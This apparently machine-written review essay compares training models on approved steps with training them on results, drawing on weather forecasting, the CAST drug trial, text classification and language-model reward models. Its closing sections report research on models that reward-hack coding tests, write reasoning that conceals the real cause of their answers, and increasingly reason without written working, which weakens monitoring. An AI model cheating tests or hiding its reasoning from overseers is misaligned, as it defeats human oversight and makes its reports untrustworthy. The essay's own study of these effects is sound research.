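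Over all days of that year, two of the three trained models predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time. The trained models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in training. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because physical laws still apply at temperatures nobody has measured. If so, HRES is a good example of a method that people endorse and that extrapolates because it follows the true mechanism.

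However, a later paper that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), found that the ranking depends heavily on how the forecasts are scored. It compared HRES with three trained models on the records of 2022. The table converts the paper's rates into rounded counts for every 100 heat records that occurred.

| Model | Records forecast | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
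|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 152 | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES catches more heat records partly because it forecasts far more of them, and about two thirds of the records it forecasts never happen. A comparison restricted to days when a record occurred leaves out these false alarms. On a score that penalizes false alarms more than misses, all three trained models beat HRES at longer lead times. Biegert and colleagues also separated the information in each forecast from the model's tendency to forecast too many or too few records. The four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that trained models, especially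 GraphCast and FuXi, gave the more informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

The trained models forecast few records because they were trained to minimize squared error, which a network does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the possible temperatures for tomorrow average 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The network forecasts 38°C, although a record is quite possible. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it might forecast 41°C.

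This explains the missing records but not the larger errors on record days. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the forecast of 38°C has a squared error of 9. A single simulation drawn at random from the same possibilities would have an average squared error of 9 + 4 = 13, because its own scatter adds to the error. So HRES must lean toward extremes or have better information, or the trained models must fall short of even the true average. Leaning toward extremes could explain the heat records, but it is less likely to explain the cold and wind records, where HRES forecast about the right number and generally still had the smallest error. Part of its advantage may come from checking the forecasts against data that the European Centre's own system produces. The rest could well be the failure to extrapolate that Zhang and colleagues suspect.

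Some newer trained models forecast a range of outcomes, which avoids the problem with averages. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them on heat in 2022 against the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics simulations. On record heat, the typical error of the trained models' average forecasts was 1.4 to 2.9°C, depending on lead time, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics simulations, while between 9% and 21% were hotter than every outcome a trained model forecast.

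After a simple statistical correction fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, the physics ensemble matched the trained models on both measures, though its probabilities for extremes were still worse. Much of the ensemble's error was therefore systematic, and forecasters could reduce it using past results without finding its physical cause.

Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature in a single year, and they do not rule out that trained models extrapolate poorly. The list of records is also uncertain. One standard weather reconstruction contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The trained models had mixed results on the first list, won clearly on the second, and won again at 5,778 weather stations. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) adds evidence from 178 tropical cyclones. The operational trained models had a larger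 relative advantage over the physics ensemble near these cyclones than they had worldwide.

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and still judged physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking weather. But almost all the evaluations they found of such forecasts used trained models that minimize squared error and give a single forecast. The case for physics-based models is therefore weaker than it looked when Zhang and colleagues published, at least for heat.

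Trained and physics-based models are also less distinct than their names suggest. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that trained models depend on physics-based models for their training data and, usually, for the starting conditions of each forecast. Physics-based models rely on approximate formulas for processes such as convection that are too small for their grids. Combining the two often works better than either alone. Messori and colleagues describe a case in which researchers ran a regional physics model inside a trained model's forecast of the surrounding weather. This extended the lead time for useful warnings of extreme rain in the 2023 North China floods from 3 days to 8.5.

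### Storms from other oceans

A controlled experiment removes some of the uncertainty about what data models were trained on. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving cyclones of Category 3 or above out of one version's data. That version had not learned from weaker storms how strong ones behave, and it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. Its accuracy on global weather did not reveal this failure, because it was about the same as that of the other versions.

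Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues call such storms gray swans, events that are physically possible but extremely rare. When they removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there to some extent, presumably because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports a similar result with a smaller model, which was trained only on cyclones in the western North Pacific but made useful forecasts in five other basins, in both hemispheres.

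Messori and colleagues report that two trained models forecast Dubai's 2024 rain up to eight days ahead, although the amount was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. They attribute the success to dynamically similar events in other regions. A meteorologist would expect such events to be informative, since air obeys the same laws in Dubai as elsewhere. The models used that stability even though nobody had programmed the laws into them.

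*The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (2021) warns that trained components often perform poorly in the hemisphere opposite the one they were trained on, because many variables change sign there. A person who knows why the signs change can correct for this in advance, but a network needs training examples from both hemispheres or a design that builds in the symmetry.

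A global model may not have to extrapolate much to predict a local record. But if similar heat elsewhere should have helped, the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues found is harder to explain, so the networks probably learn some relations that carry over between regions and others that are tied to a place. An event more extreme than any in the worldwide data would better test whether physical understanding is indispensable.

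### A treatment with a convincing explanation

Atmospheric physics is an unusually favorable case for human understanding because its basic laws have survived centuries of testing. Doctors more often have to act on a partial understanding of the mechanism. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known example.

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. This can cause extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the heart from pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to prevent sudden deaths. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes CAST as a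 test of this expectation.

The trial began in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the 1,498 patients in the comparison had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave patients the drugs to check that their extra beats decreased, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in 1989. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial, which tested a third drug, moricizine, also ended early, in 1992, with more deaths among treated patients.

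Doctors had checked that the drugs suppressed extra beats, and they were right about that part of the mechanism. But the explanation they found convincing covered only this beneficial effect and left out a harmful one. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to the drugs' action in hearts with scars or a poor blood supply.

A smaller trial shows how misleading the intermediate result could be. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave 48 people with suspected heart attacks a related drug, lorcainide, and 47 a placebo. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 treated patients the researchers could still assess had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on the placebo. By then, 9 treated patients had died, compared with 1 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective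 anti-arrhythmic agent, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the CAST case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic reasoning. Bennett Holman disagrees, arguing that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence and that the case does not justify a general preference for statistics. Holman's reading is more favorable to mechanistic reasoning, but it doesn't support the endorsement premise, which is about the methods people actually approve. If sponsors can influence what doctors find convincing, their approval is a less reliable guide to the true mechanism.

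The case can also support distrust of training for success, because doctors had judged the drugs partly by the number of extra heartbeats, a measurable result that proved a poor proxy for survival. Better understanding might have revealed the second route from drug to death, but counting deaths revealed the harm without that understanding.

### The extrapolator's circle

After CAST, doctors had to decide which other patients the result applied to. Guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to all structural heart disease, including conditions the trial had not studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* calls this overgeneralization. It notes that about eight in ten CAST patients had enrolled soon after a heart attack and few had received the procedures now used to restore blood flow.

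*Narrow therapeutic index drugs* argues that the increase in deaths does not carry over to patients whose arrhythmia starts above the ventricles. It cites a study that compared 236 such patients who took flecainide with 154 patients from a research clinic and found no significant difference in survival over six years. A comparison that small could easily miss a moderate increase in deaths, so it is weak evidence of safety by itself.

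Knowing the mechanism could help settle the matter. If flecainide kills by disturbing the rhythm in scarred tissue, patients without scars should be safer. But a doctor who relies on this argument must know that the new patients have no scars and that the drug does not harm them in another way. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. A researcher must already know a good deal about a new population to know that a mechanism works the same way there, and a researcher who knows enough to be sure may have little left to extrapolate.

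Steel thinks researchers can escape the circle by comparing the two populations only at the stages of the mechanism where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed it to people to find out which animal is the better guide, but they could study how liver cells from all three species break it down. Mice neutralize the dangerous breakdown product much more effectively than rats do, and humans resemble rats in this respect. The comparison requires some data on humans, but not the cancer rates the researchers want to predict.

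This comparison works only if researchers know which stages matter. Researchers who followed the approved explanation for the heart drugs would have checked whether the drugs suppressed extra beats in the new patients and found that they did, but they would not have checked the route by which the drugs caused harm.

This circularity also affects the mathematics of causal prediction. The worst-case theorem assumes that the target's mechanism is the same in every environment, and no amount of data from old environments can establish this for a new one. Some methods for medical prediction require researchers to mark, on a causal diagram, which mechanisms may differ between populations. Others require less causal knowledge but use data from the new population. For example, if a hospital knows its patients' ages and test results but not yet who became ill, it can give more weight to training patients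 who resemble its own.

There is little evidence on which approach works better. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, searched for ways to build clinical prediction models that keep working in new populations. They found 18 suitable papers, 8 of which used causal knowledge, and called for comparisons of the methods on simulated and real data. One of the data-driven studies combined models from five healthcare databases. Combining them improved the ranking of patients by risk in an unfamiliar database, but the predicted risks were still inaccurate.

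### Teaching models which words matter

Text allows a more direct test of human judgement, because people can point to the words that justify an answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of movie reviews without making unnecessary changes. A worker might change "gripping" to "tedious" and leave the plot summary alone. The summary then appears with both labels, so the genre it describes doesn't help a model predict the label.

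One of their networks, trained on 1,707 ordinary reviews, was 79.3% accurate on ordinary reviews and 55.7% accurate on edited ones. Adding the edited versions of its training reviews raised these figures to 81.5% and 92.0%. The 92.0% is less impressive than it looks, because people edited the test reviews in the same way as the training reviews. Doubling the training set may also have helped.

A follow-up with Amrith Setlur, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), examined the human choices more directly. The researchers replaced words at random, either in the passages that people had edited or in the rest of the text. If the edited passages carry the stable signal, replacing words in them should hurt accuracy everywhere, while replacing words elsewhere should make a model relatively better on unfamiliar kinds of text. They found this pattern across many test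 domains, and it was stronger for the passages that people had edited than for those that automatic methods had highlighted as important to a model. This is some of the best evidence for the endorsement premise, though the task is one that any fluent reader understands.

The gains do not extend to every task. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested training on edited examples for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained with the edited examples generalized no better than models trained on a similar number of ordinary ones, and were sometimes less robust.

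One explanation, from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022), is that the features people edit are robust, but they are only some of the robust features. If workers always reverse a review by changing its adjectives, a model can learn to ignore "I left after twenty minutes", which is just as good a sign that the reviewer disliked the film. Repetitive edits can also strengthen a shortcut. When workers create contradictions by inserting "not", the model learns to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

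Marking the important words, without editing them, has also had mixed results. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) studied models that first select a passage as their rationale and then predict from that passage alone. These models could ignore misleading text that the researchers added, but some failed when the added text appeared in an unusual position or used certain words. Using human rationales to train the selection step did not always help.

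In these experiments, people were mostly right about what they included, but they left out things they should have kept. Nastl and Hardt's strict causal lists had a similar weakness. This suggests using human judgement to add examples or remove obvious shortcuts, rather than restricting a model to what people have approved.

### Finding causes inside a microprocessor

People also devise the rules researchers use to look for causes. Under one common rule, Granger causality, one series of measurements counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022) examines whether a trained network can find causes better than such rules.

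They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a microprocessor with 3,510 transistors, while it ran the game Donkey Kong. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They disturbed one transistor at a time and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. This gave them the true causal links.
2. They trained a transformer on pairs of undisturbed voltage recordings from one half of the chip, labeled with the true links.
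3. They tested it on transistors from the other half, at times that were not in the training data, and gave it no access to the disturbances.

Causal links are rare. In one period, about 300 of some 36,000 pairs had one. Wang and Kording therefore used a precision-recall score, which is roughly the average share of flagged pairs that have a causal link, taken as the method flags more and more pairs. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.01 in that period.

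| Method | Donkey Kong | Pitfall | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Granger causality | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mutual information | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Wang and Kording summarize the Donkey Kong result as about 0.5 against 0.2, which favors the human-designed rules. The network did about as well on the other two games, which it had never seen. On simulated brain scans, it often scored around 0.9 when the other methods scored below 0.5. It did worse on three simulations whose data were distributed very differently from its training data.

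A method selected for its success can therefore identify causes better than general rules based on human intuition, at least within one kind of system. But the network was compared with those rules, not with someone who understands the chip. The rules were designed for any kind of data, and Wang and Kording chose fast ones that examine two transistors at a time. The network also learned from thousands of experiments that the rules did not use. People had to understand what a causal link is, and how to test for one, before they could label the network's training data.

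Knowing the wiring would not have been enough either. Disturbing one transistor at a particular moment changed none of the transistors connected to it. Disturbing a second affected many transistors at one moment and hardly any at a different moment. An engineer could explain this by tracing the state of the whole circuit, but a plausible rule such as "connected parts affect each other" would often be wrong.

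### Knowing where a method will fail

Understanding could still be valuable if it tells people when to stop trusting a method. Some limits follow from how a method works. A physics-based weather model with a nine-kilometer grid cannot represent a cloud one kilometer wide, and a meteorologist can say so before looking at any forecasts. By contrast, *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* cautions that a trained model may give wrong predictions without warning in an unfamiliar climate.

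A commenter on Ought's proposal to supervise process disputed this advantage. The commenter argued that the behavior and failures of a system optimized for a known outcome in a known environment are probably easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. People might understand each line and still not foresee what the whole program will do. On this view, developers should put scarce human effort into specifying the outcome better.

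The weather studies support this objection. Anyone who knows that a network minimizes squared error can predict, without examining its weights, that it will forecast too few extremes. Knowing that its data contain no strong cyclones is a good reason to distrust it on Category 5 storms. But Biegert and colleagues had to count heat records to find that HRES forecast about 50% too many in 2022, because nobody could easily have worked that out from the equations of motion.

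But predictions based on the objective and the data can also be wrong. The same reasoning would have suggested that trained models could not forecast rainfall twice the regional maximum, but they did in Dubai. The objection is strongest when the objective strongly favors one kind of behavior, and weaker when several strategies earn the same reward, as in the coin game.

The commenter added that inputs that make a trained system fail are probably easier to generate, and therefore easier to guard against. The results from the Go programs support only the first claim, since training them against automatically generated attacks did not make them safe.

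People who understand a method don't always know its limits, either. The explanation for suppressing extra heartbeats gave doctors no reason to expect more deaths. The warning came from safety data collected between 1980 and 1985, which linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. CAST included the drug because of those data. Doctors could set a usable limit only after the failure, by avoiding the drug in patients with damaged hearts.

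Accurate probabilities are another kind of foresight, and a system can supply them even if nobody understands its method. In Wessel and colleagues' study, record heat occurred 0.97 times as often as the trained model WeatherNext 2 had forecast, compared with 1.48 times for the raw physics ensemble and 0.72 times for the corrected ensemble. For someone deciding whether to open cooling centers in 2022, the trained model's probabilities would have been more useful than an understanding of the physics.

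That reliability was measured on past data, though, and could disappear in a different climate. Knowing a specific weakness is more useful there, if people can tell when it applies. A forecaster who knows about the soft cap can treat a trained model's single-valued forecast near the local record as a sign that the real temperature may be higher, and check it against a physics-based model before deciding whether to issue a warning.

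## Language models trained on steps or on results, tested on unfamiliar tasks

Developers have trained language models, but not the weather models, by approving their steps. They have done this mostly on mathematics problems, where a person can check whether each line follows from the one before.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues made the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Most of their models used a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. They trained one reward model on whether solutions reached the right answer, and another on human judgements of each step.

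| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement for right answers, no reward model | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement from the answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement from the step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

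The models in the first two rows got about the same number of answers right, but raters found faulty steps in roughly 40 of 200 correct solutions from the first and 23 of 200 from the second. The raters often disagreed. The two rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

The last three rows weaken the case for paying people to judge steps. A reward model trained only on whether answers were right did as well as one trained on human step labels. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step judgements than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in arithmetic.

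OpenAI's 2023 study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems, from a collection of competition mathematics called MATH. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The reward model trained on human labels for each step picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. Lightman and colleagues then tested both reward models on recent school and competition exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and mathematics, with 100 solutions per question. The step-trained model scored 72.9% and the answer-trained one 63.8%.

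The step-trained reward model's lead over the result-trained one grew from 5.8 points on familiar problems to 9.1 on the exams, as we would expect if the argument for endorsed methods is right. But the two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Step labels also did better in a smaller, better-controlled experiment in the same paper. In both cases, the reward models only chose among solutions written by the same network, so the result is about recognizing good reasoning in unfamiliar subjects. It doesn't show that a model rewarded for good steps would reason better in those subjects.

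### Copying a solution and getting feedback on one's own

Uesato and colleagues count imitation of human solutions as a process-based method, and many later papers do the same. This classification matters for a well-known result that seems to favor training on outcomes.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, the instructions listed their values as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning on results raised accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while training the model further to imitate worked solutions lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, and imitation lowered it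 to 1.3%.

The worked solutions used a method anyone would endorse, reading the rule and applying it. But "a jack is worth 10" fits every training example equally well, and a model that copies solutions can learn that instead. The execution premise fails here because the model didn't learn the method people endorsed.

The same tie was present in reinforcement learning, where the jack was also worth 10 in every training game. Reinforcement learning may have done better because it strengthens things the model already does, such as reading its instructions, and changes less of the rest. It also needed some imitation first, because without it the model did not follow instructions well enough to learn much from rewards.

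Step-level feedback can accept several valid next steps, while imitation trains the model on the one in the demonstration. Step-level feedback also applies to the model's own attempts, including its mistakes, and this difference matters more in longer tasks. If a model has a 2% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step, it will leave the path in about a third of 20-step tasks, and the demonstrations don't show how to continue from there.

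Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowCoder-A1*, describe this problem in systems that answer questions by querying a database of facts. Earlier systems learned by imitating sequences of queries that researchers had derived from the correct final query, so they saw only ideal steps. They then coped badly with failed queries and empty results. KnowCoder-A1 learned mainly from whether its answers were right. On a standard test, it scored 3.3% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier system of this type, and up to 11.1% higher on the part that requires generalizing to unseen kinds of question. It used a twelfth of the training data.

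Its training did include some guidance on method, however. The model was first trained on examples that stronger models wrote when given hand-made demonstrations of planning and self-correction. The researchers also discarded any example whose answer did not appear in the retrieved evidence, even if the answer was correct. This rule concerns how an answer is reached, and it is probably useful when the facts are unfamiliar.

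So both results are evidence against teaching a model endorsed methods by showing it approved solutions and hoping that it picks up the approach. Neither is much evidence against step-level feedback, which is a different way of training.

### How step checkers cope with harder problems

Reward models that score individual steps have become common since 2023. Some are trained on human labels, which are expensive. A cheaper method has a network continue from a given step many times and labels the step by whether those attempts reach the right answer. These labels look like process supervision but come from outcome data, as if a rater judged each step by how such steps had usually turned out.

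*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares many such models on ProcessBench, a test where the checker must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The table shows scores out of 100 on problems from four sources, with the hardest on the right. TIPS is the paper's own method.

| Checker | What its labels recorded | Grade school | MATH | Olympiad | OmniMath |
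|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human judgement of each step | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Whether attempts from that step succeed | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | No labels | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with TIPS | Whether the whole solution is right | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 |

The top two rows use the same model, which does 6 points better with human labels than with outcome-derived ones on grade-school problems and 37 points better on the hardest set. This is perhaps the best support for human judgement among these comparisons. Whether a step is correct does not depend on the network, but a label based on later success depends on what one particular network can do from that step, and this may change a great deal when the problems get harder.

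In the other two rows, however, a newer and smaller model with no training as a checker beats the one trained on human labels on three of the four sets, and TIPS beats both without any step labels. Whether the checker reasons in words before it scores a solution seems to matter more here than who labeled the steps.

### Learning to check steps from answers alone

TIPS shows a model a problem and a candidate solution. The model writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or not, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, and the step labels don't affect it. After training on 3,200 solutions, the average ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for one version of the model and from 60.3 to 85.2 for a version already trained to reason at length.

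Fan and colleagues explain the improvement with an inequality. Measured in bits, and taking what the model knows before it starts thinking as given:

information in the thoughts about the steps ≥ A − B − C

- A is how uncertain the outcome is before the model starts thinking.
- B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's rate of wrong verdicts.
- C is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the correctness of every step were known.

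Suppose that half the solutions are right and that telling which ones takes some thought, so A is 1 bit. If 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong, B is 0.47 bits. In mathematics C is close to zero, so the thoughts must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If a superficial cue, such as the length of the solution, already predicts the outcome with 90% accuracy, A falls to 0.47 bits and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Even with A at 1 bit, the minimum is only 0.03 bits if C is 0.5, as it might be in tasks where attempts can fail for reasons other than a bad step.

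The inequality guarantees less than it appears to, because a verdict is a yes or a no. The right-hand side can therefore never exceed one bit, and "there is a mistake somewhere" can supply that bit without locating the mistake. This problem appeared in one experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a weaker model, quickly improved its verdicts, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect that it had found a shortcut. A sibling model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from a stronger model improved at both. When the researchers had Qwen3-4B output labels without written thoughts, training improved its step score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with the thoughts.

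The gains were also smaller outside mathematics. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, average accuracy at finding the first bad step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points for three models, though one model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on one dataset. An agent can fail because it never ran a necessary search, and then there may be no bad step to find.

Better checking did little to improve the final answers either. On a range of mathematics problems, the checkers chose among eight solutions to each. The untrained reasoning model picked a correct one 72.8% of the time, and the TIPS version 73.3%.

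Long chains of steps make it harder to learn from outcomes. Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that if every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, the outcome's information about the earlier step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps between them. In an example about chip manufacturing, each stage keeps at most 85% of the signal. With 10,000 tested wafers, a factory can trace failures back about 47 stages, and ten times as many wafers would add only about 14 more. Running many attempts from the same starting point adds limited information because the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts gives no more information than ten independent ones.

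The rate of blurring depends on the task, though. A mistake that no later step can repair still clearly affects the result a hundred steps later, as long as the other steps usually go well. The theorem is about how much data it takes to learn which steps are good, and doesn't address what happens when conditions change. It therefore gives a reason to want feedback on steps in long tasks, but one unrelated to causal invariance.

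### Rewards for steps that do not add up

How a developer combines step scores also matters. Emadi points out that a chain of 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time, averages 99 correct steps but is entirely correct only 37% of the time. A reward for the share of correct steps hardly distinguishes a sound argument from one with a single fatal error.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used a reward of this kind to train a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K. A program compared the numbers in the model's steps with those in a reference solution. The step-trained model answered 63.7% of test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for a model rewarded only for final answers. When the two rewards were combined, putting 90% of the weight on steps gave 61.1%, and putting 90% on the final answer gave 49.3%, lower than either reward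 alone.

The paper's summary also says that step rewards made the reasoning more valid, but its measurements suggest the opposite. On 45 test problems, about 10 solutions from the step-trained model had no contradictions or unsupported jumps in their reasoning, compared with 18 from the answer-trained model and 25 from the model before training. The mixture with a small weight on the answer did best, with 27. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because the program rewarded matching numbers without penalizing steps that contradicted each other, and the step-trained model wrote long chains with many contradictions. This process supervision relied on a crude automatic test, and a person reading the same solutions would have approved fewer of them.

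### Why mathematics is a weak test

Most of these experiments use mathematics because the answers are easy to check, but mathematics is a poor test of the argument for endorsed methods. A valid step in algebra is valid in every environment, whatever the hospital, country or year, so the stability premise holds automatically for sound mathematical reasoning. The endorsement premise is nearly as safe, because a competent person can tell whether a step follows without guessing what will stay the same elsewhere.

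Mathematics allows some test of the selection premise, because a model can still learn shortcuts there. For example, every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so a model that rounded its results would not be penalized in training but would fail on problems with fractional answers. A rater who saw an unexplained rounding step would object to it. Testing models on unfamiliar mathematics can therefore show whether step feedback removes such shortcuts.

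The comparisons described here cannot show whether people approve of the right steps when the facts themselves may change. For example, a model reasoning about a patient might write, "The patient has high blood pressure, so diabetes is more likely." A doctor would accept this step. But the strength of the link depends on the population, and the step may be misleading in a clinic where every patient is being treated for high blood pressure. To give good feedback, the doctor would have to judge which relations will hold for the model's future patients, and people's record on such judgements is mixed. A fair test, which none of these comparisons provides, would train some models on steps and others on results for a task such as medical diagnosis or economic forecasting, then test them on data from a different hospital or decade.

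### Correct answers reached for bad reasons

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues tested whether bad reasoning behind a good result affects what a model does later. They gave a model programming problems with an instruction that encouraged it to cheat by tailoring its code to the tests. They then removed the instruction and trained the model only on the solutions that did not cheat. After this training, the model cheated more often than it had before.

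All of the training solutions were honest, but the reasoning before them discussed cheating more than usual, and the model apparently learned from that as well. Every solution would have earned a reward for honest results, though a person who read the reasoning could have rejected many of them. Because the researchers' instruction provoked this reasoning, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary training.

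In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with the case for good steps. They trained transformers to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a search algorithm and then the path. For some networks, they paired each maze with the search steps for a different maze, so the path was correct but the steps were unrelated to the maze. These networks did about as well as those trained on the proper steps, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

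The two findings are compatible if the effect of written steps depends on what the model has already learned about their meaning. A large language model has learned from plenty of text about cheating and its consequences. The maze networks started with no such knowledge, and the search steps may have given them little more than extra computation before the answer. If so, approving or correcting those steps would not have changed how the networks solved the mazes.

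### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

The natural way to find out whether reasoning produces an answer is to intervene on the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in several ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer immediately.
- They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
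- They reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning.
- They replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length.

Filler did not improve accuracy the way real reasoning did, and rewording made little difference, so the content of the steps had some effect on the answers. When the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, the answer often changed on some tasks but rarely on others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on the reasoning.

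The results of these tests can be ambiguous. If inserting a mistake into the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used its reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake, as it should. Cutting the reasoning short avoids that ambiguity but introduces another, because a model that can produce the answer without its reasoning can still write an accurate account of why the answer is right, just as a teacher can explain a sum without working it out.

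Another approach is to plant a cause of the model's answer and check whether it appears in the written reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models a few example questions with the answer options reordered so that the correct one was always (A). The models tended to choose (A) on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. Their written reasoning contained plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and the pattern hardly ever appeared in it. The models were using a spurious correlation, and a person approving the steps one by one could easily have missed it.

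A model needs written reasoning when a problem takes more computation than the model can do without it. That limit has risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models that AISI tested, the limit was about 6 minutes.

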